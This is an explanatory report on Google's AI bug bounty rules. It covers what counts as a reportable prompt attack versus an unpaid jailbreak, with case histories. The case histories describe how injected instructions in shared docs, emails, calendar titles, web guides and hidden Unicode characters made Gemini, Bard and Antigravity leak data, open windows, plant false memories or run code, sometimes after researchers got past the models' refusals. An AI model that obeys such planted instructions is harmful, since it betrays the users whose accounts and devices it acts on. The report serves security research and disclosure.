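# Google's AI vulnerability reward programs and what they count as a reportable jailbreak

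## Bug bounties, prompt attacks and the history of Google's program

Google pays outside researchers who find security flaws in its AI products, such as the Gemini assistant and the AI features in Google Search, through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP). It opened the program on 6 October 2025. For the two years before that, it handled such reports under an older program that covered misuse of its products. Many of the reports concern prompts, the written instructions given to a generative AI model. Google pays for some attacks in which a prompt harms another person's account or data. It does not pay for jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce output that its safety rules forbid, because it classes them as content problems.

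### What a bug bounty is for

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report flaws in its products. Someone who finds a flaw could instead publish, sell or exploit it, any of which can put users at risk before a fix exists. The bounty offers money and public credit for going to the company first, so the company has time to fix the flaw.

Google calls each of its bug bounties a Vulnerability Reward Program, or VRP. The main one has run continuously since November 2010 and covers, in principle, any Google web service that handles reasonably sensitive user data. Google has separate programs for Android, the Chrome browser, open-source software and cloud computing. Its *Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer payment and public recognition only for vulnerabilities that Google doesn't already know about. When Google extended its bounties to generative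 AI, Richardson and Hansen (2023) justified the step in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* by pointing out that outside researchers find some of the biggest vulnerabilities before the companies that make the products do.

Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, researchers may test attacks only on their own accounts and must never try to reach anyone else's data. They submit a short proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works, and security engineers assess it. A panel then sets the reward amount at its own discretion. Google can cancel the program at any time and does not guarantee payment. Most disputes about jailbreaks are over whether they are "in scope", which therefore means only that a report is eligible for a reward. Google may still want to hear about an out-of-scope problem through another channel.

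### Security vulnerabilities and abuse risks

Google distinguishes two kinds of problem that a researcher might report. A security vulnerability is a loophole that needs fixing. An abuse risk is a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Because the danger is often part of the feature, Google would usually rather keep the feature and add protections that stop people from exploiting it at scale.

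The company's standard example comes from Google Maps, where anyone can review a business. An attacker might find a way to submit enough fake reviews to shift a listing's rating without triggering Google's detection systems. The code is working as designed, but the technique still qualifies for a reward because it exposes a weakness in the protections around the feature. A report that one particular business's ratings look fake does not qualify, and Google handles it through its ordinary complaint channels.

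A second example in the rules is an app that lets people upload their contacts to see which friends already have an account. But somebody could run millions of lookups to build a database of users for a spam campaign. A quota on lookups protects against this.

For abuse risks, Google's panel weighs impact against probability. Impact includes privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and the number of people at risk. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand, such as a victim's account ID or access to the victim's device, and on how likely the victim is to notice. Google warns that these reports can take more than a week to assess because its engineers have to review the existing defenses and study what would motivate a real attacker.

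Google started the Abuse VRP for this second kind of problem and put its first rules for AI in that program.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

These attacks are easiest to tell apart in a single product, such as an assistant built on a large language model that can read its owner's email, answer questions about it and send replies. The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the owner's requests and the messages in the mailbox. It processes all three as language and has no fully reliable way to tell a command from text that merely contains one.

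In a jailbreak, a user persuades an AI assistant to produce text it would normally refuse to give, such as instructions for making something dangerous. The user types the attack as a prompt and sees the result on their own screen, and nobody else's mailbox or account changes.

A direct prompt injection enters through the same place as a jailbreak but overrides the developer's instructions. For example, the developer might have restricted an assistant to questions about email and told it to keep its instructions confidential, and the user might type something that gets it to reveal them. The output need not be dangerous. The two categories overlap because many developers include safety rules in their instructions, and a request that defeats those rules is both a jailbreak and a direct injection.

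An indirect prompt injection needs no cooperation from the account owner. A stranger sends an email containing instructions. When the owner later asks for a summary of the day's messages, the model reads that email with the rest and carries out the instructions as if the owner had given them. The owner did nothing unusual and may never find out. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* reports Google's own example, an injection that makes a model summarize all of a person's email and send the summary to the attacker. The owner is a victim in the sense that matters throughout Google's rules, a person other than the attacker whose account, data or decisions the attack affects.

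Google's umbrella term is "prompt attacks", which Google (2023) defined as adversarial prompts that let someone influence a model's behavior, and so its output, in ways the application's developers did not intend. This definition covers all three cases above. Google classified attacks by what they did and to whom, rather than as direct or indirect. A prompt injection that secretly changed a victim's account was eligible from the start.

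Press coverage has sometimes blurred this distinction. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* said that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues all fall outside the AI VRP. But the email example shows that some prompt injections qualify, and the same article lists data theft and changes to a victim's account among the effects that Google rewards. A researcher who took the exclusion literally would not have submitted the reports that Google most wants.

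Indirect injection also doesn't fit neatly into the older distinction between vulnerabilities and abuse risks. It looks like a vulnerability because it can let a stranger act inside someone else's mailbox. But the assistant exists to read email and act on written requests, and Google could not turn that off without withdrawing the product, so the remedy looks more like the protections around Maps reviews. While Google kept separate rules and reward tables for the two kinds of problem, researchers had to guess which kind an AI flaw was.

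### From the White House commitments to a separate program

Google's AI bounties grew out of voluntary commitments that Google and other AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. TechRadar's *Google adds generative AI threats to its bug bounty program* described one of these commitments as advancing the discovery of vulnerabilities in AI systems. Google presented the expansion of its bounties as one of its most important steps toward meeting the commitments.

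The detailed criteria followed on 26 October 2023. They drew on the work of Google's AI red team, a group of employees who attack the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, and they covered five families of attack:

- prompt attacks;
- the extraction of sensitive material from a model's training data;
- the covert manipulation of a model, whether through a hidden trigger or through tampering with its training data;
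- inputs that reliably cause a security control to misclassify something;
- the theft of a confidential model's architecture or its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

Researchers could also submit any other flaw that met Google's ordinary standards for a security or abuse issue. In addition to the jailbreak exclusion, Google would not pay for copyright complaints or for harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer to a harmful question that was already online.

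These criteria repeatedly refer to a victim. For instance, Google would reward model manipulation only when somebody used the model's output to change a victim's account or data. Producing bad output in one's own session was out of scope from the first day, so Google excluded jailbreaks two years before it launched the AI VRP. In December 2023, Crisp, Keller and two Google colleagues restated this position in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products*, an article for a security trade publication.

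Google (2025) counted more than 150 reports in the first year of its AI bounties and said that one in six had led to key improvements. An invitation-only hacking event on language-model products brought in 35 more. The company's first such event devoted to AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, produced over 70 reports, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. By then Google had said it would widen the scope of its AI bounties during the year.

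Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, two of Google's security engineering managers, called the AI extension of the Abuse VRP a huge success for the company's work with researchers. But they conceded, in remarks quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, that the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear" and that there had been confusion about how Google handled abuse issues involving AI. Some confusion was probably unavoidable because Google had placed its AI criteria in a program for the misuse of working features. Stealing a model's weights or extracting private training data is hard to describe as misuse of a feature, and an indirect injection could be classified either way.

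Google responded with a separate AI VRP, which *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced on 6 October 2025. The company moved AI issues out of the Abuse VRP and into a single set of rules that lists abuse and security rewards together. One panel now reviews every AI report and, in the wording SecurityWeek quoted, issues "the highest reward possible across the abuse and security tables", so researchers no longer lose money if they mistake an abuse risk for a vulnerability or vice versa.

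Google kept the same boundary around content issues, but stated it more prominently and told researchers to report them through in-product feedback, the reporting function inside each Google AI product. After the reorganization, the distinction between security and abuse matters much less for payment. When someone gets a model to misbehave, eligibility now depends more on whether Google sees a security or abuse issue or only bad content.

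### The rules in 2026

Google revised several of its other bounties during 2026, largely because AI tools had changed who could find bugs and how quickly. In March it tightened the rules of its open-source program after a surge of AI-generated reports. Some of these reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw, while others described real coding errors in parts of a program that never run (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws.

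Google then overhauled its Android and Chrome programs in the spring. Paganini (2026), in *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, reported higher top rewards for Android and lower payouts for Chrome. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the open-source program, saying the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, and promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. In November it added a large reward for attacks that gain full administrative control of its cloud systems, according to Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*.

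The AI VRP stayed open through the October suspension. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, still listed it as the place to report flaws in open-source projects closely linked to Google's AI products. Google urged researchers shut out of the open-source program to look for flaws that its other programs cover. That advice may well send more reports, good and bad, to the AI panel.

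None of these announcements changed what the AI VRP covers, and Google's review of 2025 included no revision of the AI rules in its plans for 2026. Google could have edited the rules page without announcing it, but there was no public sign of a new version by early December 2026. The rest of this report refers to the rules from the October 2025 launch.

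## Prompt attacks that Google pays for

Google's 2023 criteria listed two kinds of prompt attack that qualified for a reward without further conditions. The first was a prompt injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account or assets. The second was an injection into a tool whose response is used in decisions that directly affect victims.

In the account case, an instruction hidden in an email might make the model delete an appointment from the owner's calendar. The decision case is less obvious because the model itself may change nothing. Android Authority's *Google's ready to pay up to $20,000 if you can break Gemini* (2025) mentions a prank in which a job applicant adds a line to a résumé that makes a recruiter's AI tool put a flan recipe in its correspondence. That prank is too harmless to earn a reward. But if the line made the tool rank the applicant first,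 the recruiter would be choosing whom to hire based on an answer the applicant had dictated. If the tool were Google's, a report of that attack would have a good chance of earning a reward.

Both kinds of attack have a victim and a consequence beyond the text. The model's output doesn't have to be offensive or dangerous, and the injected instruction can be as bland as "delete the next event". The condition that the victim cannot see the injection is consistent with how Google assesses abuse reports generally, since a victim who notices an attack might stop it.

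### The eight categories of the AI VRP

The AI VRP replaced the 2023 list with eight categories, which TechRadar lists as S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The letters apparently stand for security and abuse. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, a flaw counts as an AI issue only if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of it. An ordinary login flaw on a site that also hosts a chatbot would presumably go to a different program.

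Rogue actions, the top category, are attacks that change a victim's account or data and have a clear security impact. Google's example, which OODA Loop reported, is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home, the company's smart-home system, unlock a door. The next category, sensitive data exfiltration, covers leaks of private information that the user did not approve, such as an email summary sent to an attacker.

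The other six categories pay much less. SecurityWeek described what most of them cover:

- **Phishing enablement** means planting web-page code on a Google-branded site so that it stays there and other users see it, with no warning that the material came from a user. The result has to be convincing enough to fool someone.
- **Model theft** means extracting a model's weights.
- **Context manipulation** means a lasting change to the environment in which a victim's AI operates.
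- **Access control bypass** means getting at data that a permission check should have kept out of reach.
- **Unauthorized usage** means switching on features on Google's servers without permission.
- **Cross-user denial of service** means persistently stopping a product from working for other people.

Context manipulation is the most abstract of these. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack that seems to fit. Gemini stores "Saved Info" about its user, which carries over from one conversation to the next. A single successful injection can add an entry that, for example, makes Gemini recommend a particular investment from then on.

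Two of the eight categories, model theft and unauthorized use of a feature, cover harm to Google and don't require harm to its users. So the 2025 rules cover somewhat more than harm to users, although every category still requires more than objectionable text.

### Product tiers and reward amounts

The size of a reward also depends on the product. The flagship tier consists of the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, including Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes the coding agent Jules, the less central Workspace applications and AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models. A third tier covers AI features in other Google products, with some exceptions.

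SecurityWeek reported the amounts for the top two categories. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for three of the lower-paying categories and smaller amounts for the rest. The lowest reward is $100, according to VPNHub's *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*.

| Category | Who bears the harm | Base reward |
|---|---|---|
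| Rogue actions | Owner of the account or data | Up to $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Owner of the data | Up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Phishing enablement | Other visitors to the site | Up to $5,000 |
| Model theft | Google | Up to $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | The assistant's user | Up to $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Owner of the data | Below $5,000 |
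| Unauthorized usage | Google | Below $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Other users | Below $5,000; $100 in standard products |

Maximum rewards drop steeply after the second row. In a flagship product, an attack that takes someone's private data can earn three times as much as one that steals the model. The maximum for taking private data is the same in flagship and standard products, perhaps because a leaked email does the same damage whichever product leaks it.

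These are base amounts. Google adds the same bonuses for report quality and novelty as in its main VRP, and they can raise a single reward to $30,000. A researcher has to verify the attack and explain the threat in plain language. Researchers who don't want the money can give it to charity, and Google offers to double the donation.

Google's door example shows how these rules combine. An attacker sends a calendar invitation whose title contains an instruction to unlock the front door. When the homeowner later asks the Gemini app what is on this week, Gemini reads the title and Google Home unlocks the door. This is a rogue action because the model's reading of the title is an integral part of the flaw, the homeowner is the victim, and an unlocked door is a clear security impact. The Gemini app is a flagship product, so the base reward is up to $20,000, and bonuses could bring it to $30,000.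 For the same attack through a standard product, the base would be up to $15,000.

### Two attacks on Bard

The best-documented early cases involve Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. In September 2023 Google let Bard read users' Gmail, Drive and Docs. Researchers quickly found they could extract private text by having Bard display an image.

Bard's answers could include images, which the user's browser automatically fetched from whatever web address Bard supplied. If the address contained private text, the request delivered that text to whoever ran the server. Google defended against this by limiting the sites from which Bard's page could load images, but the list of allowed sites included broad Google domains where outsiders can run their own programs.

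Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes an attack that began with a shared Google Doc disguised as a notice from a legal department. The document instructed Bard to print the first 20 words of the user's conversation inside an image address, and included a few worked examples because Bard misplaced the text without them. The address led to a small program on a Google domain, which copied the words into the attacker's document. The attack ran once the user brought the shared document into a chat with Bard. Google received the report on 19 September 2023 and confirmed a fix on 19 October, after the researcher asked about its status. Google had not changed the list of permitted sites and seemed to be filtering the data that could go into an address.

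*We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024) recounts a very similar discovery. At a Google hacking event for language-model products, Roni Carta and Justin Gardner started testing Bard's new email access within minutes of its announcement. Their prompt asked Bard to copy the last email in the inbox into an image address. When Bard refused to produce an address on the domain they wanted, they used a Google redirect and disguised part of the domain name. Google paid $20,000 for the report, plus $1,337 for the event's third "coolest bug".

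The prompt Carta published would be typed by the inbox's owner, so on its own it shows a person leaking their own email to a server they chose. It was valuable because a stranger could deliver similar instructions in a document, as the Embrace The Red attack demonstrated. Google's rules restrict researchers to their own accounts, so a proof of concept will often look like someone attacking themselves. The panel has to judge whether the same method would work against another person.

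Only part of the $50,000 in Carta's title was for prompt attacks. Carta, Gardner and their collaborator Joseph Thacker also reported ordinary software flaws, including one that let a Bard user get a description of someone else's uploaded image. Another flaw, which could tie up part of Google Cloud's console, earned them $1,000 plus a $5,000 bonus. They received another $1,000 after their question about how Google signed certain requests led its engineers to find a badly chosen secret key in their own code.

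The two cases show what Google considered worth fixing and, at least in Carta's case, worth a large reward before it published its AI criteria. The event ended before publication, so neither case shows how a panel applied those criteria.

### From leaked text to opened windows

By 2025 Google's assistant could do much more than read. Nassi and colleagues tested 14 attack scenarios on the Gemini web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed the victim's email address and a way to send them something, such as an email or calendar invitation. Many people's calendars add invitations automatically.

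In the smart-home attacks, the researchers put their instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Gemini has a central model that plans the work and passes tasks to specialized agents, such as one for the calendar and one for the home. As a precaution, only the central model can start an agent, but it also reads what each agent returns. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent returned the title containing the instructions to the central model, which could start other agents to carry them out.

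The instructions directed Gemini to wait until the user typed something like "thank you" and then call the home agent. In the demonstrations, such a reply opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights. Other attacks deleted calendar events, and on Android phones an injection could start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user to the attacker.

Nassi and colleagues reported all this to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defenses and met the researchers in March. It broadened the range of risky actions that need the user's explicit approval, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original prompts with many variations. In a response that the researchers printed in full, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks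 working on Google's products. Google thanked them for their contributions but did not mention a payment.

If the researchers had reported these attacks after October 2025, opening a window would have been a strong candidate for the top reward, because it gives a burglar a way in and they rated its effect on safety as severe. Deleting a calendar event is a weaker case. It changes the victim's account, which was enough under the 2023 criteria, but the rogue-action category now requires a clear security impact, and the researchers rated the damage as minor.

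In January 2026, after Google's fixes, the security firm Miggo reported another attack by calendar invitation, which Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) also covered. Gemini reads the full details of calendar events to answer questions about the owner's schedule, and Miggo used that access to get around Google Calendar's privacy controls. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* says that the attack exposed private meeting data and created deceptive events, and that Google confirmed the findings. An instruction to summarize some meetings and create an event resembles an ordinary request, which makes it harder for a classifier to recognize as malicious.

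Google does not always pay for a flaw it fixes. Embrace The Red also reported that Colab, Google's online tool for writing and running code, had an image flaw like Bard's. At the time, Colab's assistant did not read the contents of a user's notebook, so an attacker had no obvious way to plant instructions there. The researcher predicted that Google would add this ability, making the flaw serious. Google fixed the flaw without paying a reward and later added the ability. This suggests that Google bases rewards on what an attacker can do now, even when it chooses to fix a weakness early.

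### How much Google has paid

Google paid over $55,000 for about 150 reports from the first year of its AI bounties, according to its review of 2024. That is less than $400 per report, but many reports probably earned nothing. If Google had paid only for the one in six that led to key improvements, the average payment would have been about $2,200.

Live events have paid far more. The event at which Carta's team worked on Bard drew 35 reports and paid more than $87,000, so the three researchers took home over half of the money. Google's review also lists the attack from *Hacking Google Bard* among that event's reports. The Tokyo event in April 2025 drew over 70 reports and paid more than $400,000, or roughly $5,700 per report. Google invites selected researchers to these events, and at the first one its engineers sat in the room and checked the source code on request, so the higher averages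 are a poor guide to what an uninvited researcher can expect.

When Google opened the AI VRP in October 2025, it said that researchers had earned more than $430,000 for AI-related reports since 2023. That total is hard to reconcile with Google's other figures, which add up to at least $455,000 for the Tokyo event and the first year of ordinary reports, or $542,000 if the earlier live event is included. Google may have left some event rewards out of the count or paid them later, but it has not explained the difference.

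Press reports agree that Google paid about $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025 but disagree on how much of it came from the new program. Heise's *Google: $17.1 million paid out in bug bounty program 2025* put the AI VRP's share at $390,000, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* put it at $350,000, a discrepancy that remains unresolved. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* credited the AI VRP with the entire $890,000. That cannot be right if the sum includes the Tokyo rewards, because the program did not exist in April. Google's shorter review of the year gives no total for AI and refers readers to an extended version for each program's results.

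Even the lower figure is large for a program that had been open for less than three months. Part of it may come from an October event in Mexico City, where researchers earned $566,000 for flaws in AI, Android, cloud and other products. AI flaws accounted for about 5% of the $17.1 million Google paid across all its bounties in 2025. Rewards for Chrome and Google Cloud were each around four times as large as those for AI, but AI rewards were well above the $482,000 Google paid for other kinds of abuse.

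The AI total may also leave out some relevant work. Google added categories for flaws in AI features to its Chrome program in 2025, and its Android program rewarded researchers who found weaknesses in the version of Gemini that runs on phones. Some of those weaknesses let an attacker get past the lock screen.

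## Jailbreaks and the borderline cases

Google's October 2023 AI criteria excluded jailbreaks in a single row of a table. Google would not pay researchers for generating "violative, misleading, or factually incorrect content in your own session", and gave jailbreaks as its example. "Violative" content breaks a product's rules about what it may produce. The same row excluded hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact and can occur without an attacker.

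The phrase "in your own session" limits the exclusion. A researcher who prompts Gemini into a false answer in their own session earns no reward, but a report may qualify if a stranger's hidden instruction puts the same false answer into a tool that someone else uses to make a decision.

The 2025 rules exclude jailbreaks, alignment issues and direct prompt injection, in which the user's own instructions override the developer's. An alignment issue is behavior the developers didn't want that occurs without an attack on the model, such as flattering a user instead of correcting a mistake.

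Like SecurityWeek, Infosecurity Magazine made the exclusion sound broader than it is by listing "prompt injections" without saying that indirect ones can qualify. Heise was more accurate, explaining that making the AI hallucinate or look foolish is not enough, but that an injection hidden from the victim that alters their account does qualify.

### A test for borderline cases

Google generally pays for a report when the attack harms someone other than the attacker and does more than put words on a screen, for example by changing an account, steering a decision or disclosing a secret. The harmed party can be Google itself, as when someone steals a model. This test is an interpretation of the rules, not one Google has published, and the reward panel can decide otherwise.

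An ordinary jailbreak fails on both counts, and an injection that unlocks a stranger's door passes on both. Other attacks are harder to place, and the 2023 criteria dealt with several of them by making eligibility depend on one further fact:

| Attack | Eligible if | Not eligible if |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a system prompt | It contains sensitive information | It contains nothing sensitive |
| Reconstructing training data | The data is sensitive and not public | The data is public or harmless |
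| Planting a hidden trigger in a model, or poisoning its training data | The model's output changes a victim's account or data | The output changes only what the victim reads |
| Fooling a classifier | It is a security control, and an attacker can reliably exploit the error | The error offers no feasible way to harm users or Google |
| Copying a model | The copy gives the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | The copy is inexact, or the model is not confidential |

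These criteria are no longer in force, but they still help with cases that the AI VRP's eight categories leave vague.

A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to a model, which Google's table calls the preamble. Getting a chatbot to recite it is a direct prompt injection. This is harmless if the text only tells the model to be polite and stay on topic, but an attacker could use a password that a developer has left in it. Under the 2025 rules, Google doesn't pay for direct injection on its own, so a leaked password would probably have to qualify as sensitive data exfiltration or access control bypass.

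Models memorize some of their training data, and certain prompts can make them repeat it word for word. Extracting a private medical record this way would count as reportable, unlike an encyclopedia entry, because the person it describes loses their privacy even though the attacker sees only text. Google's table also calls this attack "membership inference", but security researchers normally use that term for working out whether a particular record was in the training data, without recovering it. That weaker result would not meet the table's requirement of a verbatim reconstruction.

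**Poisoned training data.** An attacker could seed the web with pages that teach a model to give out a fake customer-support number, so that people who ask for the number call a scammer. These people are victims, but the 2023 criteria exclude the report because the model changed only what they read.

This result is hard to reconcile with the rule on injections into decision-making tools, under which text alone can qualify if someone acts on it in a way that directly affects a victim. Google may have set a stricter rule for poisoning because a false answer caused by poisoned data looks much like an ordinary hallucination. The 2025 context manipulation category might cover some of these attacks, but it seems to be aimed at an individual user's assistant environment rather than a shared model.

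A classifier sorts inputs into groups, such as spam and legitimate mail. Google would pay for a string of characters that reliably gets malware past an AI scanner, because someone could use it against many people, but not for a picture that makes a photo app mislabel a dog.

The 2023 table doesn't define "security control". AI companies often use classifiers to block dangerous requests, so a researcher could argue that a prompt that reliably gets past one has defeated a security control. That argument would probably fail, because the row on jailbreaks covers the situation more specifically and the forbidden answer still reaches only the person who asked for it.

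SecurityWeek described the AI VRP's model theft category as covering only the weights, so a researcher who worked out just the architecture might no longer qualify.

### Harmful answers and jailbreaks used as a step

In 2023, Google excluded harmful uses that other tools already make possible. One of its examples was giving answers that are already online. If a jailbroken model explains how to pick a common lock, for instance, the user learns nothing that a web search wouldn't have turned up. Google's other example was finding a flaw in open-source software, which programs that scan source code could already do.

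The criteria don't address harmful answers that are unavailable elsewhere, such as an unpublished method for making a toxin. A reward for one is unlikely, because the exclusion of jailbreaks has no exception for novelty or danger and covers the technique the researcher would have used. This holds even though a researcher could infer from the exclusion of available answers that Google meant to pay for the others. The two-question test also makes a reward unlikely, because at the time of the report the answer has reached only the person who asked, and any victims would come later. The 2025 exclusion of jailbreaks makes a reward even less likely.

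A jailbreak earns nothing on its own, but an attack that uses one against somebody else, for example to steal their email, can still qualify for a reward. Models sometimes refuse an injected instruction because it looks dangerous, so the attacker has to overcome the refusal first. Carta's team had to get past a refusal by Bard, and Google paid for the finished attack. Such an attack also meets Google's definition of an AI issue, since it depends on changing the model's answer.

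### False memories

In December 2024 Johann Rehberger, the researcher behind the blog Embrace The Red, reported a way to plant false information in Gemini's long-term memory. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* describes the steps. A user uploads a document from an untrusted source and asks for a summary. Instructions hidden in the document make Gemini include a covert request to save certain information. The request takes effect when the user later sends a reply the attacker anticipated.

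Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* reports that Google rated the attack it describes as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Under Google's reward table for abuse reports, that combination earns public credit but no money. A rating one step higher on either scale would have earned $100 to $500.

Rehberger objected that the effect on an individual could still be significant, since a false memory might influence later answers and decisions. He compared it to memory corruption in ordinary software, which security engineers treat as serious. But he acknowledged that Gemini displays a notice whenever it saves a memory, so an attentive user could spot and delete the entry. The notice also weakens the case under the 2023 criteria, which required an injection to be invisible to the victim.

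The attack is more likely to qualify under the 2025 rules. According to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, context manipulation must work "without significant user interaction". A false memory is persistent, as the category requires, but the victim has to upload the document, ask for a summary and then reply. A version that arrived by calendar invitation and needed only a routine question about the day's schedule would be a stronger candidate.

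### Hidden characters in Gemini

In September 2025, Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail reported that Gemini was vulnerable to "ASCII smuggling". The technique uses special characters that most screens do not display but the model still receives. In one demonstration, described by Cyber Security News, the visible prompt was a request for five random words, but hidden characters contained a different instruction. Gemini printed "FireTail" instead of the words.

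That demonstration has no victim, but Markopoulos also described attacks on other people. vict0ni explains in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* how an attacker could send a calendar invitation with an ordinary title such as "Meeting" and hide further text in it. The calendar's owner sees nothing odd, but Gemini also reads the hidden text and can give the owner false details about the event, including who organized it. Hidden text in an email could similarly turn Gemini's summary into a phishing message.

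Google declined to act. It told FireTail that this was not a security bug and that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*). Social engineering means tricking a person into doing something harmful, such as clicking a link or revealing a password. On this view, the user still takes the dangerous step, and TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reported that Google left responsibility with the user.

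FireTail argued that people trust Gemini as a personal assistant because it can read their mail and calendar. In its tests, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the technique, while Grok and DeepSeek did not. A defense is evidently possible, but that doesn't address Google's point that a fix would leave users just as easy to trick.

Google's refusal fits the two-question test, since the calendar attack has a victim but its direct effect is a misleading answer. But the effect of hidden characters depends on what the model can do with them. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* recounts how, in November 2025, Rehberger used them to make Google's new code editor run commands on a developer's computer. He had first reported the weakness when Gemini was still called Bard, and he argued that every product built on Gemini inherits it until Google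 addresses it in the model or its API. Researchers are therefore better off reporting a complete attack on a particular product, since Google may not consider the technique alone a security issue.

### Known issues in Antigravity

The code editor was Antigravity, which Google released that month. Its AI agents write software, run commands and browse the web for developers. Researchers began reporting flaws in it within days.

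PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack that begins when a developer asks Antigravity to follow a programming guide from the web. Instructions hidden in the guide make Gemini collect passwords and private code from the project. Gemini then has its browser agent open a web address that contains them, which sends them to the attacker. In one of five weaknesses Rehberger described, instructions in a source file made the agent download and run a program. The models usually refused, and Rehberger needed several tricks to get around the refusals. He considers such refusals mere suggestions, because nothing outside the model enforces them.

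These attacks pass both parts of the test because the developer is a victim and the attacker gets passwords or control of a computer. But Google does not pay for issues it already knows about, and it listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection on a public page of known issues for Antigravity. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the listing made such reports ineligible for rewards. He also quoted a researcher whose report Google had marked as "intended behavior". Google pays for neither kind of report, but "intended behavior" suggests that nothing needs fixing, whereas Google said it was working to fix the known issues.

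Google's defenders can say that it was open about the risks. Analytics Insight's *Google’s Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reported that the company invited outside researchers to submit bugs and promised public updates as it released fixes. The rule on known issues also has an ordinary purpose, because a bounty is meant to buy information the company lacks.

The researchers were less satisfied. PromptArmor described Google's approach as a disclaimer. Rehberger said that Google started documenting the problems only after reports came in, and guessed that the release had caught its security team off guard. He had reported several of the same flaws in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. The public record does not show whether Google knew of those flaws when it released the product or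 learned of them from the first reports, or whether it paid any of the earliest reporters.

The known-issues page still left researchers one way to earn a reward. By default, Antigravity let the agent decide whether a command was safe to run without asking. In *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, ndevtk (2026) writes that Google asked researchers to file a report if they could make commands run with automatic execution switched off.

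Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security found an attack of roughly this kind that bypassed Secure Mode, a stricter setting meant to stop the agent from running code without permission. The attacker could run any code through an injected instruction because it used a route that Secure Mode did not check. CyberScoop reported that Pillar told Google on 6 January 2026 and that Google fixed the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty. The effect on the victim was much the same as in the attacks that Google had listed as known issues, but this one bypassed a protection that users had deliberately turned on.

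## Why Google does not pay for jailbreaks, and the objections

Google gave little explanation when it excluded jailbreaks in 2023. The closest it came to a reason was a note, in the table's row on copyright, that its AI products already had a dedicated channel for reporting content issues. It gave fuller reasons in October 2025, in Parsons and Bennett's post launching the AI VRP and in Kotsovinos and Flynn's broader announcement on 6 October. All four argue that a bounty is the wrong way to deal with content issues and that in-product feedback is a better one.

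### Quick rewards and slow fixes

According to the launch post, as quoted by SecurityWeek, a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". A VRP is meant to encourage people to report security and abuse issues directly to Google by offering "timely, valuable rewards". Content issues take longer to fix, and Kotsovinos and Flynn described the remedy as "long-term, model-wide safety training".

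When someone shows that a chatbot can leak an inbox through an image address, engineers can reproduce the leak and fix it by restricting the addresses. A jailbreak usually gives them nothing so specific to fix. The model learned from examples which requests to refuse, and a jailbreak is a kind of request that those examples didn't cover well. A safety team would want to see many such failures before retraining the model, and by then it would be hard to tell which report had made the difference or how much it was worth.

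OpenAI's public safety bounty similarly excludes disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". The quotation comes from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that criticizes both companies for the exclusion.

But indirect prompt injections, which Google does reward, can take just as much work to fix as jailbreaks. Google needed several new defenses, not a simple patch, against the calendar attacks that Nassi and colleagues reported. Google also doesn't have to wait for a fix before paying a reward, since the panel can judge a report once engineers have reproduced the attack.

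Google's argument is stronger against paying for individual bad answers than against paying for universal jailbreaks. A model can produce any number of bad answers, and the safety team learns very little from each one. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Someone who finds one can give engineers a method they can repeat and use to check whether their fix works.

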